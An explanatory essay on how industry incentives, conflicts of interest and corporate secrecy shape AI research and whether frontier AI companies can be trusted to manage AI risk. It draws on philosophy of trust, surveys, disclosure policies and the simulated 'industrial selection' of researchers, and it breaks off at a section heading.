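# Industry and academic incentives in AI, and whether companies can be trusted to manage AI risk

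## Who builds AI, who studies it, and what trusting a company means

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They also employ many of the scientists who study those systems, fund some of the outside research on them, and decide most of the safety measures that apply before a product is released. Whether the public can reasonably leave those decisions to companies is one of the central disputes in AI policy, and much of it concerns incentives. An incentive is a reward or penalty, such as a bonus for shipping on time or a fine, that makes one choice more attractive than another.

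The dispute is mostly about frontier companies, those that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American examples. Universities are the other main place where AI research happens, and for a long time they were the more important one.

### Two kinds of employer

A company needs revenue, or investors who expect it. Its managers answer to those investors and care about release dates because customers may go to whoever ships first. A researcher at a frontier company can earn a great deal, often partly in shares, which are worth more if the product sells.

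An academic's career depends on published papers, grants that pay for students and equipment, reputation among other specialists, and eventually tenure, the permanent post that a university awards after a trial period of several years. A professor can have a good career without a single paying user, but probably not without papers, even with a popular product. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example of how this affects the choice of work. A small improvement in a well-explored area may interest a company, while an academic looking for new scientific insight may see little in it. Academics are not disinterested either, since the need to publish something new also distorts research.

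### How the balance moved

Until the early 2000s, companies and universities did roughly equal amounts of AI research, according to Eastwood's *Study*, an article for MIT's business school. In a 2023 analysis in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson attributed the later shift toward industry to companies having pulled ahead in data, talent and computing power, all of which modern AI research needs.

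Large technology firms collect data as a by-product of their business. WhatsApp users alone sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a follow-up to the *Science* article. Access to computing power depends on money. In 2021, the average industry model for image recognition was 29 times larger than the average academic one. Canadian academics' demand for AI chips from their national computing service grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the service could meet only a fifth of that demand. US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about as much as Google had spent on one subsidiary, DeepMind, in 2019.

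Companies used the same money to hire people. They recruited AI faculty from American computer science departments at eight times the 2006 rate, and took a growing share of new PhDs. The results appear in the Brookings figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs taking jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
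| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry, alone or with a university, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

A large industrial presence causes little trouble in other fields. In pharmaceuticals, Thompson told Eastwood, universities can do basic research such as finding new drug targets at reasonable cost, and companies pay for the clinical trials. Basic and applied research are harder to separate in AI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, in 2017, and companies put this basic research into products almost at once. Anyone who wants to improve a model like ChatGPT has to build on the whole model, which the company owns. So universities cannot simply do the basic research and leave the applied work to companies.

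Thompson said industry's lead "isn't something to vilify", because it brings cheaper and better products, and academics everywhere use free software that Meta and Google first wrote. He worried about research that serves the public but makes no money, including independent checks on the companies' own models. Companies also fund this line of research. Accenture, Microsoft and IBM are among the funders of FutureTech, the MIT project that Brookings lists in the article's disclosures.

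Those figures are now dated, but the gap in model-building has stayed wide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's AI institute, counts 95 "notable" models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own, five came from collaborations between industry and universities, and two came from elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for heavy citation, so a modest university model built to answer a scientific question would probably be left out. The list is still strong evidence of who works at the front of the field.

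Most AI papers, by contrast, come from academia, which produced 68% of them in 2024. Industry produced 11.5% worldwide and about a quarter in the United States. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, Stanford HAI found 19 from industry in 2022 and six in 2024. Academics may have regained some scientific influence, or companies may have stopped publishing their best work. The citation counts are consistent with both explanations, but the second also fits the companies' growing secrecy about their models.

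Most new AI PhDs still go into industry, although some secondary accounts of the Index say that the flow of talent into industry has reversed. In 2022, 280 new AI PhDs from universities in the United States and Canada went into industry and 79 into academia. In 2024, 288 went into industry and 145 into academia, and industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. (The 2024 share is just under 63% if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.) A Stanford HAI summary line mistakenly describes industry's share as flat, when it was the number of graduates that stayed flat. The shift toward academia is real and runs against the story of an academic exodus, but industry's share is still only a little below the level that Ahmed and his colleagues found alarming. The figures also cover only first jobs, so they don't include professors who leave for companies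 in mid-career.

Access to computing power also remains unequal. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* reports that industry groups publishing at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, used hardware five times more powerful than that of other groups, though the divide may be smaller in China. Money does not decide everything, though. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than Grok 4, a large commercial system. It matched Grok 4 on several tests because its makers had carefully cleaned and selected their training data.

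The most important trend for trust is that companies are disclosing less about their models. In 2020 about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open for four. Customers could reach 45 of the 95 only through an interface that sends queries to the company's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size, the amount of training data or the training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI also reports that transparency about such models fell in 2025 after improving the year before. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information, since training details help competitors and could help people strip out a model's safeguards. But without these details, outside researchers have a harder time reproducing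 a company's results or checking its safety claims.

### What "AI risk" covers

The term "AI risk" covers several different problems. One is misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance by having it find a way into a hospital's computers. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but an AI system might give a nurse the wrong dose or delete records it was supposed to tidy. Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Finally, there are everyday harms to users and to people whom AI systems judge, such as invented facts in an answer, or the gender and racial bias that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru demonstrated in commercial facial-recognition products in 2018.

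In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 33% said the opposite. But 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Who bears the harm matters as much as how it happens. A customer who keeps getting false answers can complain or cancel. But a patient whose hospital has lost its records to an attacker using an AI tool may not be a customer of the company that made the tool, and may never learn which company it was. Economists call this second kind of harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not choose it and who neither pay nor receive anything for it. How far externalities set profit against safety is a large, separate question, but they already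 complicate trusting a company because many of the people at risk have no dealings with it.

### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers distinguish between trusting something and relying on it, although the two are much the same in everyday speech. The distinction is useful here.

The modern discussion of trust owes a great deal to *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 paper by the philosopher Annette Baier. It starts from the fact that nobody can guard everything they care about. The owner of a stamp collection, for example, must sometimes leave it with somebody else, who could look after it or ruin it. On this view, trusting someone always involves giving them some discretion, and so accepting that they could harm you. It also involves a belief about them, which Baier's later lecture *Trust* describes as a usually unspoken belief in their goodwill and competence.

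Reliance requires less than trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an alarm clock to explain Baier's test, which is that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down", whereas reliance can only be disappointed. A person who relies on the clock will be late and annoyed if it fails to ring, but will not have been betrayed. People can also be the objects of mere reliance. Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that neighbours could tell the time by it. He was not walking for their benefit, so he would not have betrayed them if he had stayed in bed one day.

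Russell Hardin, a political theorist, called trust "encapsulated interest" in his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (in a passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). In his view, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. A shopkeeper who wants me to come back has a reason not to cheat me, even if there is no warmth between us.

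According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trusting groups, institutions or governments only where that trust shares important features with trust between people. One of these features, goodwill, is difficult to attribute to a company. Its founders may have goodwill, but founders leave, boards replace chief executives, and new investors arrive with other plans. Hardin's version of trust applies to companies more easily, since a company can have an interest in keeping its customers.

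Hardin's account, however, applies only partly to frontier companies. Encapsulated interest depends on a relationship that both sides want to continue. These companies have that with paying customers and, to some extent, with governments, but not with the hospital patient, who was never a customer. The incentive also weakens when one decision could be worth more than all later business, or could do so much damage that no later business is left to protect. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk have these cases in mind. Hardin's account therefore gives a decent reason to expect a company to behave well over a billing error, but a much weaker one when the risk is a disaster.

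These definitions draw on both writers. Relying on a company means acting on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever its reasons. Trusting it means relying on it while leaving it discretion, and expecting it to take your interests into account when it uses that discretion. Trustworthiness is a property of the company rather than an attitude towards it. A company is trustworthy if it has the competence, motive and outside constraints that make it reasonable for others to rely on it.

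A purist would object to the third item in that list. If I inspect your work every day and can fine you for mistakes, I may rely on you, but on Baier's view I don't trust you, because I have left you no chance to prove yourself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats it as an open question whether monitoring beyond some threshold rules out trust altogether. If Baier is right, people who demand audits of AI companies are asking to replace trust with reliance, which seems sensible. Constant checking damages something valuable between friends, but a member of the public loses very little by not having that kind of relationship with a software company, and mainly needs to know whether depending on it is reasonable.

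### Three conditions, and two firms that fall short

Competence here means being able to build a powerful model, find out what it might do, and prevent the worst of it. Outsiders have trouble judging the last two abilities because, as Stanford HAI found, companies rarely report their frontier models' results on the standard tests of responsible AI. Motive means that the company's decision-makers want to avoid harm, including harm to strangers, enough to give something up for it. An outside constraint is anything other than the company's own will that penalises or prevents careless behaviour, such as a law, a court, an inspector with access, an insurer, or a customer who can leave.

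A firm with skilled staff and regular visits from a regulator might pass every inspection but take no precautions that inspectors won't see. The public can reasonably rely on such a firm only for what inspections cover. That could be most of what matters for a factory chimney, because smoke is easy to measure, but it is not very much for an AI model at present, given how little companies reveal about training. The company also often decides which tests to run, since it knows the model best, and it can exploit this without lying by not testing for problems it would rather not find. Inspection doesn't remove the need for trust either, because the public must still judge whether the inspector is competent, honest and free to report.

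A second firm has the opposite problem. Its leaders are sincere and its safety team is good. A week before a release, the team finds something worrying that would take four months to investigate. But a rival is about to launch a similar product, the next round of investment depends on the release, and the leaders believe (perhaps correctly) that the rival is more reckless than they are, so they go ahead. This is the effect of race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead. Good intentions don't protect the public when competition keeps a firm from acting on them, and the firm's belief in its own goodwill may even make things worse by giving it a reason to think it must stay in front.

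A constraint would help both firms in different ways. The first would behave better for fear of being caught. The second could take the four months without falling behind, provided the rule bound its rivals equally. This is why a sincere company might ask to be regulated, though a cynical one might ask for the same thing.

In September 2026, four leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, endorsed a possible pause in AI development after a series of hacking incidents. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes how quickly critics attacked the idea. The technology investor Gavin Baker accepted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sincere in proposing new rules, but said they "would be good for his business over the long-term". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown arranged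 by the leaders could preserve their lead. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, hoping to raise $100 billion. None of this proves bad faith. A well-meaning firm that could not risk pausing alone would want a joint pause, but so might a self-interested firm with a lead to protect, and outsiders cannot tell them apart until safety and profit conflict.

That is an argument for not relying too heavily on motive, which is the hardest of the three conditions to observe and the easiest to lose when management changes. Motive still matters, because neither inspectors nor rules can cover everything, and what a company does in those gaps depends on what its people want. A company with excellent motives and no constraints might deserve to be relied on, but outsiders would have no good way to tell it apart from other companies.

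### Public distrust

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of the Americans surveyed had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. The poll also found that 86% wanted to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were against. About a week later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of respondents to an Associated Press poll thought AI was moving too fast, while 8% thought it was moving too slowly.

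Opinion elsewhere is milder. Across 30 countries in 2025, 48% of people agreed that companies using AI would protect their personal data, according to survey figures reported by Stanford HAI. That question is narrower and covers a much broader set of companies, so the result is not easily compared with the American one.

Americans have little confidence in government on AI either. Only 31% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country in the survey. The average was 54%, and the highest figure was 81%, in Singapore. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

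Polls measure how much people trust AI companies, not whether the companies deserve it. Most respondents have never read a company's safety rules, and a careful company could be unpopular for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear for jobs. Informed critics have more specific complaints, including some about the people who are supposed to check the companies. According to Olson, many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models for their analysis. Anthropic has suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a possible outside evaluator for the industry. Sceptics responded by listing financial and personal ties between the two.

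## Conflicts of interest in AI research

The sceptics who object to METR as a judge of Anthropic are alleging a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie that tends to make someone's professional judgment less reliable, whether or not they act on it, so the sceptics don't have to show that METR has ever softened a finding. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest when she has to choose a drug for a patient, even if she prescribes a competitor's.

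### What counts as a conflict

Michael Davis and Andrew Stark's 2001 book *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* has a fuller definition. A person has a conflict of interest if she is in a relationship that requires her to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and has a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. The interest can be money, a loyalty or an emotion. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) applied this definition to research on language technology. A scientist usually exercises judgment on behalf of her readers, most of whom cannot rerun her experiments, but she may also do so for a student, a journal or a government that asks for advice.

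Bias is an actual slant in a judgment or a set of results. A conflict of interest does not always produce it, and researchers with no ties can also be biased. People treat ties as a warning sign because industry-funded medical studies have tended to favour the funder.

Misconduct is an act, such as inventing data. Under *Publishing ethics*, Cambridge University Press' rules for the journal *Philosophy of Science*, authors should declare competing interests, while investigations and retractions are mainly for fraud and serious error. A professor who declares a company post has done nothing wrong under those rules, but knowingly giving a false affiliation is misconduct.

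Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Experts with conflicts of interest can contribute to it if officials depend on their advice. But it can also happen when nobody at an agency has a personal stake, for instance because the companies supply all of the agency's information.

Davis and Stark's definition is very broad. Foster (2011), writing on an Oxford ethics blog and perhaps half joking, argued that everything about an ethicist's life raises a potential conflict, including having been bullied at school. If so, the term doesn't help decide whose work needs a second look unless the word "special" narrows it. Company ties are special in a practical way. A salary or a grant leaves a record that others can check, and its likely influence is much easier to interpret than that of a childhood experience, since Google would obviously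 want a study of Google to be favorable.

### How common the ties are

The closest tie between academics and AI companies is a joint appointment, in which a professor keeps a university post and works part of the week for a company. Companies also give grants that pay for students and equipment. Gifts of computing credits or early access to a model may be worth more to a university group than cash, because academics are so short of chips. Doctoral students take internships at companies and hope for job offers. Professors also consult for fees, found companies and own shares. These ties have legitimate uses. Academics get data and equipment they could not otherwise afford, and companies get to know people they might hire.

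Bosten and Kleinberg tried to count company involvement in research on how computers process human language. They downloaded the papers since 2000 from the main conferences, workshops and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and kept the 58,687 that were readable and had usable affiliations. They searched the affiliation under each author's name for brand names such as Meta and corporate abbreviations such as "Ltd", and counted a paper as having a conflict if at least one author had a company affiliation.

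By that measure, 27.65% of the papers had a conflict, and more than one in three did in 2024. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022, so it appears to have leveled off in the latest years. Prestigious venues had more company authors. The share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, compared with 18% at workshops.

These figures measure how often companies take part in published research, not how often researchers have conflicts of interest, which Davis and Stark define as belonging to a person. About a quarter of all the papers had both company and non-company authors, and another 2.68% had only company authors, but the count does not show how many academics on the mixed papers also held a company post. The method also misses many ties that do not appear in an author's listed affiliations. A professor who consults for Google, owns its shares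 and runs her experiments on its free credits counts as a pure academic if she lists only her university. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS and the other general machine-learning conferences.

A study of social media research, a neighbouring field, suggests that many industry ties go undisclosed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, using public records to find recent funding, employment or collaboration that linked their authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in print. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. So did 34% of the academics who edited papers in the sample and about 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named.

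The test was strict enough that an author publishing in *Science* about Facebook could count as tied for having written a paper with a Microsoft employee four years earlier, which the author might honestly not have thought of as a conflict. The ties were also concentrated. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. But public records were a poor guide to funding. When checked against editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The search could also miss shares, consulting and unrestricted gifts.

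Evidence on computer science itself is older and cruder. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology firms' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the large majority of the computer science faculty in that study had at some point worked for such a firm or received money from one. This is a broad measure, since it would include a single fellowship in graduate school.

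Companies also sponsor the conferences where researchers present their work. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) covers 172 highly ranked conferences between 2000 and 2024. Wang searched their websites and printed proceedings and recorded 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies, excluding nonprofits and companies that only exhibited. All but four of the conferences had a corporate sponsor at some point. The share with corporate sponsors rose from under 50% to over 70% in the late 2000s. After 2015, sponsorship grew especially strongly in machine learning and computer vision, and one vision conference had more than 100 sponsors in 2017. There was no comparable rise at conferences on the theory of computation, which has fewer obvious products. Sponsorship dipped after 2020, possibly because conferences moved online during the pandemic.

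Wang counted sponsors but not how much they gave, so the study cannot show how much any conference depends on them. The study treats sponsorship as a sign of quality and ranks conferences by it, whereas Abdalla and Abdalla saw sponsorship as a problem. They found that from 2015 to 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent affiliation to a large technology firm. The exception, a workshop on AI in finance, featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

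Conference sponsorship creates only a weak tie between an ordinary author and the sponsor. Most speakers get nothing from the sponsor beyond perhaps a cheaper ticket. Organisers are more exposed to conflicts of interest, because they choose the speakers and need the sponsors to come back the next year.

### Hard cases

Free credits from an AI company can create a conflict of interest in one project and not in another. Suppose a doctoral student runs her experiments on such credits. If she uses the company's model to sort old newspaper articles by subject, the company has almost no stake in what she finds, so this is hardly a conflict. If she is testing whether the model leaks private data, and will later have to ask for more credits, she has a reason to go easy on the company. A cautious author declares the credits in both cases. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported that a research centre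 to which two of them belong had received cloud-computing credits from Microsoft.

A professor whom a company employs one day a week has a conflict of interest whenever she publishes or gives advice on something that affects the company. How much she stands to gain matters more than how much of her week she works there, and if she is paid in shares, she could gain more than her university salary. Casper and his colleagues give an example from policy. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules on AI. Five of its seventeen authors had company roles that it did not mention, among them a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Casper and his colleagues disagree with the article's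 approach, which gave them a motive to look for conflicts, but a legislator reading it would still have wanted to know about these roles.

An outside evaluator who hopes to get access to a company's next model has a conflict of interest, because that hope could bias her judgment. A confidentiality agreement with the company is not strictly a conflict, since it restricts what she can report rather than how well she judges. Readers need to know about both, because even an honest evaluator may publish a reassuring report that leaves out what the company would not let her discuss.

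Bosten and Kleinberg explain conflicts of interest in terms of academics who also have a company affiliation, yet their count includes papers written only by company staff. A company scientist with no academic post has no conflict if she owes her judgment only to her employer, because her interest and her duty coincide. But when she submits a paper to a scientific conference, she is asking readers to rely on it, which seems to give her a duty to them too. Her conflict is easy to see on the paper, where her employer's name appears next to hers, but less visible when she anonymously reviews a paper from a rival company.

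### What disclosure can do

The usual remedy is to require authors to declare their ties, but the rules vary. *Science* asks authors to declare ties from the previous five years, *PNAS* four and *Nature* three. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* covers outside support for the work over the previous 36 months, and authors complete it after the conference has accepted the paper. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* (2026) also requires authors, reviewers and organisers to register their conflicts in the reviewing software. The ACL had no compulsory statement for authors when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, and they suggested adding a checkbox to the submission form.

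*Philosophy of Science* shows an author's conflict-of-interest declaration to its editors but not to anonymous reviewers. NeurIPS reviewers don't see the funding statement before acceptance either. This is reasonable, since a list of grants could reveal who the author is. But it means that disclosure mostly helps readers and does little for the reviewers who advise on what to publish.

Most philosophy journals do not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. In 2026 two philosophers of science, Craig Callender and Cailin O'Connor, organised an open letter proposing that every philosophy journal require authors to disclose ties that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) quotes the proposal, which covers jobs, consulting, grants, investments, unpaid work and close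 personal relationships with company employees. It also covers "in-kind access to data or models", so a student given free credits to use a company's model would have to declare them.

O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, argued that a company can influence a field without anyone breaking a rule, by supporting honest researchers whose questions suit it. Those researchers may never notice. A reader cannot detect this influence from any single paper, but conflict-of-interest declarations across many papers would make the pattern visible. They also pointed out that medicine has gone much further. In the United States, a public registry lists companies' gifts to doctors.

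The philosopher Victor Kumar replied in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a post on the blog Open Questions. He concluded that philosophy is not exempt, even though an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who paid for it, because an author still chooses which questions to raise and which objections to dismiss, and readers can't see those choices. He therefore accepted compulsory disclosure, but thought the letter went too far by including personal relationships and asking for declarations on papers already published.

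Kumar's larger complaint was that the letter overlooked a stronger pressure in the other direction. He argued that journals prefer papers that criticise AI and that grants go to people who find ethical problems with it, so a few enthusiasts with company money hardly bias the field. Callender answered that industry-funded work on tobacco and climate change had also been a minority, but had still had a large effect on public debate. Kumar may be right about the direction of academic incentives, although he offers no count of papers. But readers can learn more about a particular author from a consulting contract than from a pressure that affects nearly everyone in the field. Kumar's argument is a reason to worry about academic incentives as well as company money, and he agrees that it doesn't justify hiding company funding.

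Others worried about the burden of disclosure. Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, said that he could not possibly work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over twenty years. A register of interests that each academic keeps up to date would help with future trips, at least, and save authors from compiling a new list for every paper.

The more basic objection to disclosure is that it leaves the tie in place. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a declaration only indicates that a problem exists, and they favour ending or severely reducing such relationships. Fossil Free Research's *Open Letter* makes a similar demand of British and American universities that take research money from fossil-fuel companies. Kumar pointed out that the tobacco comparison supports the same conclusion, because nobody would be satisfied if Philip Morris's researchers merely disclosed the tie in a footnote. Callender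 replied that he and O'Connor want "transparency, not disassociation", though he thinks cutting ties is justified in some special cases, such as tobacco.

Disclosure also works only if authors comply and readers know how to use the information. Many authors seem not to comply, judging by the 42% figure from social media research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier paper led by Bak-Coleman, proposes that journals audit old papers for undeclared interests.

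Shi, an editor at the magazine ProMarket, described an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which people rated papers with possible conflicts of interest. Specialists in a paper's field marked it down least, experts from other fields marked it down more, and the general public marked it down most. The specialists may have been better at judging the work on its merits. They may also have been reluctant to think badly of colleagues, in which case disclosure has the least effect on the readers best placed to find flaws. Magali Eben, a competition-law scholar whom Shi interviewed, added that nobody has a sound way to measure how far such papers should be marked down.

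I would not conclude from this that universities should refuse all company support.

Giorgio Monti, who chaired the committee that drafted a disclosure policy for competition-law scholars, told Shi that many universities are chronically short of money and need outside funding. He added that "safeguards need to be richer than just disclosure", and pointed to Dutch rules that require researchers to publish their findings even if the funder dislikes them. The University of California accepts tobacco money but puts it through a special review. An International Science Council article mentions another option, a pool that companies pay into and universities control.

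With a pool, no researcher would have to please a particular company to get a grant. A pool could provide computing power as well as cash, but it would work less well for access to unreleased models, because only the company that built a model can let outsiders examine it.

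## How company funding and secrecy can shape research findings

A funding pool would change who pays researchers, but each company would still hold the data about its own product. That gives it several ways to influence scientific findings without bribing anyone or fabricating results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes these methods. Most of its examples come from social media, especially Meta, though its argument also covers search engines and AI. The paper relies on selected examples, which can show that these things happen but not how often.

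### Research inside the company

The simplest way for a company to shape research findings is to keep unwelcome ones private. In 2025 four Meta staff members gave the US Congress internal documents that they said showed the company had hidden research on risks to children from its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children who used the headsets. Some staff had worried since 2017 that children were lying about their age to use the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

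That could be true of some of the data. But the alleged legal advice is more worrying than the deletions, because if research is never done, there are no findings to leak.

Technology companies are unusually likely to come across evidence that their products cause harm. An asbestos manufacturer had to decide to examine its workers' lungs, whereas a social network records what its users do as part of its ordinary business. Scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* treats the leaks so far as a sign that companies have suppressed much more research. This is plausible, but the leaks are not enough to estimate how much.

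A company can also publish only its favorable findings. In 2023, Facebook employees reported that hate speech had fallen substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once in response to a surge of hate speech during the 2020 protests. Hate speech rose and then fell on all platforms in that period, so almost any measure taken near the peak would have seemed to work. Facebook had presumably tried other measures over the years, but Bak-Coleman and his co-authors knew of no published Facebook study of one that failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Facebook's first attempt worked or whether earlier attempts failed and went unpublished.

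A study's design can favor one conclusion even when the company publishes the study in full. The clearest example is the choice of threshold for statistical significance. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they observed if there were no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if p is below 0.05, and a stricter threshold makes a significant result less likely.

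In a 2010 study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. They used the usual 0.05 to show that the platform could raise voter turnout. Later, Meta and a group of academics studied possible harms around the 2020 US election, and this time the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform. The raw p-value was 0.015, below both earlier thresholds. After the correction, the q-value was 0.076, and the researchers concluded that the effect was not significant.

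The correction was good practice, because someone who tests twenty outcomes at the 0.05 level should expect about one to pass by luck even if there are no real effects. The papers also had mostly different authors and appeared up to fourteen years apart, so this is not good evidence that anyone at Meta picked thresholds to hide a harm. But even the corrected figure would have been below the 0.1 threshold that Meta's researchers used for well-being, so a reader who saw only that benefits were found and harms were not would be comparing the results of different tests.

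The same election project provides a more troubling example. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the research, and the published study did not disclose them. Meta had an obvious reason to take extra care during an election. But the measures meant that the platform had less harmful content than usual, which the journal's reviewers did not know when they judged the study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* compares this to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody measures the pollution.

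### Paying researchers who already agree

Companies have a reason to fund academics because research by their own staff looks less legitimate than independent work. Soda companies have done this for years. Systematic reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding are much more likely than other reviews to report no clear link between sugar and obesity.

Companies can change a body of research without changing any researcher's mind, by funding scientists whose honest methods already give favourable results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes this process, called industrial selection.

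One historical case is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected that drugs to suppress it would save lives, but they disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was wary of the drugs and counted deaths, an expensive method that took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

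Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he took company money, and he went on publishing and became influential. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

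This story also involved ordinary conflicts of interest, so Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgment. Twenty researchers choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. Giving nothing is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug. In each round, every researcher tries the option she currently thinks is better, then revises her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. But researchers define success in different ways, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and her replacement learns a method from an existing researcher, most likely one who runs a lot of trials.

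The company then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin. These payments made the community less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger payments made it less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, the money had no effect because the company had no basis for choosing among them. When methods varied widely, the simulated researchers often ended up with the wrong answer even without company money.

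Suppose, in a smaller, invented example, that a product is harmful and ten honest labs study it. Five sensitive labs use methods that detect the harm 80% of the time, and five insensitive labs use methods that detect it 20% of the time. If every lab runs one study, the sensitive labs will find harm four times on average and the insensitive labs once, so on average half of the ten studies will find harm.

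Now suppose a company pays the insensitive labs to run four studies each. The sensitive labs still produce five studies, and four of them find harm. The insensitive labs produce twenty, and four of those find harm. In total, 8 of 25 studies (32%) find harm, though no lab changed its method.

Company funding can keep distorting findings after it stops. If labs train new scientists in proportion to the number of studies they run, 80% of the next generation will learn the insensitive methods. Ten new labs with that mix of methods would find harm only 32% of the time, even without company money.

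Public funding does not necessarily help. Suppose a government agency pays for ten more studies by the original labs. If it favours the labs with the most publications, all ten go to the insensitive labs, and 10 of 35 studies find harm (29%). If it ignores company-funded work when it compares applicants, all the labs look equally productive, each gets one more study, and 13 of 35 find harm (37%). Likewise, in Holman and Bruner's simulation, an agency that rewarded total output made the bias worse, while one that disregarded company-funded trials reduced it. In the real case, many of the company-funded heart researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

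This problem arises when readers count studies without knowing which methods work. A reviewer who knew the labs' methods would not be reassured by the 17 studies that found no harm, because 16 of them came from labs that usually miss it. But cardiologists did not agree on which methods were misleading until the 1989 trial. Researchers who test AI models for dangerous behaviour are probably in a similar position, since the field is young and they are still working out which tests to trust.

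Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that researchers with six or more papers on social media in leading journals almost always had a tie to a social media company. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but the finding is only weak evidence for it, because companies may prefer to work with people who are already prominent.

### Blaming users and keeping outsiders out

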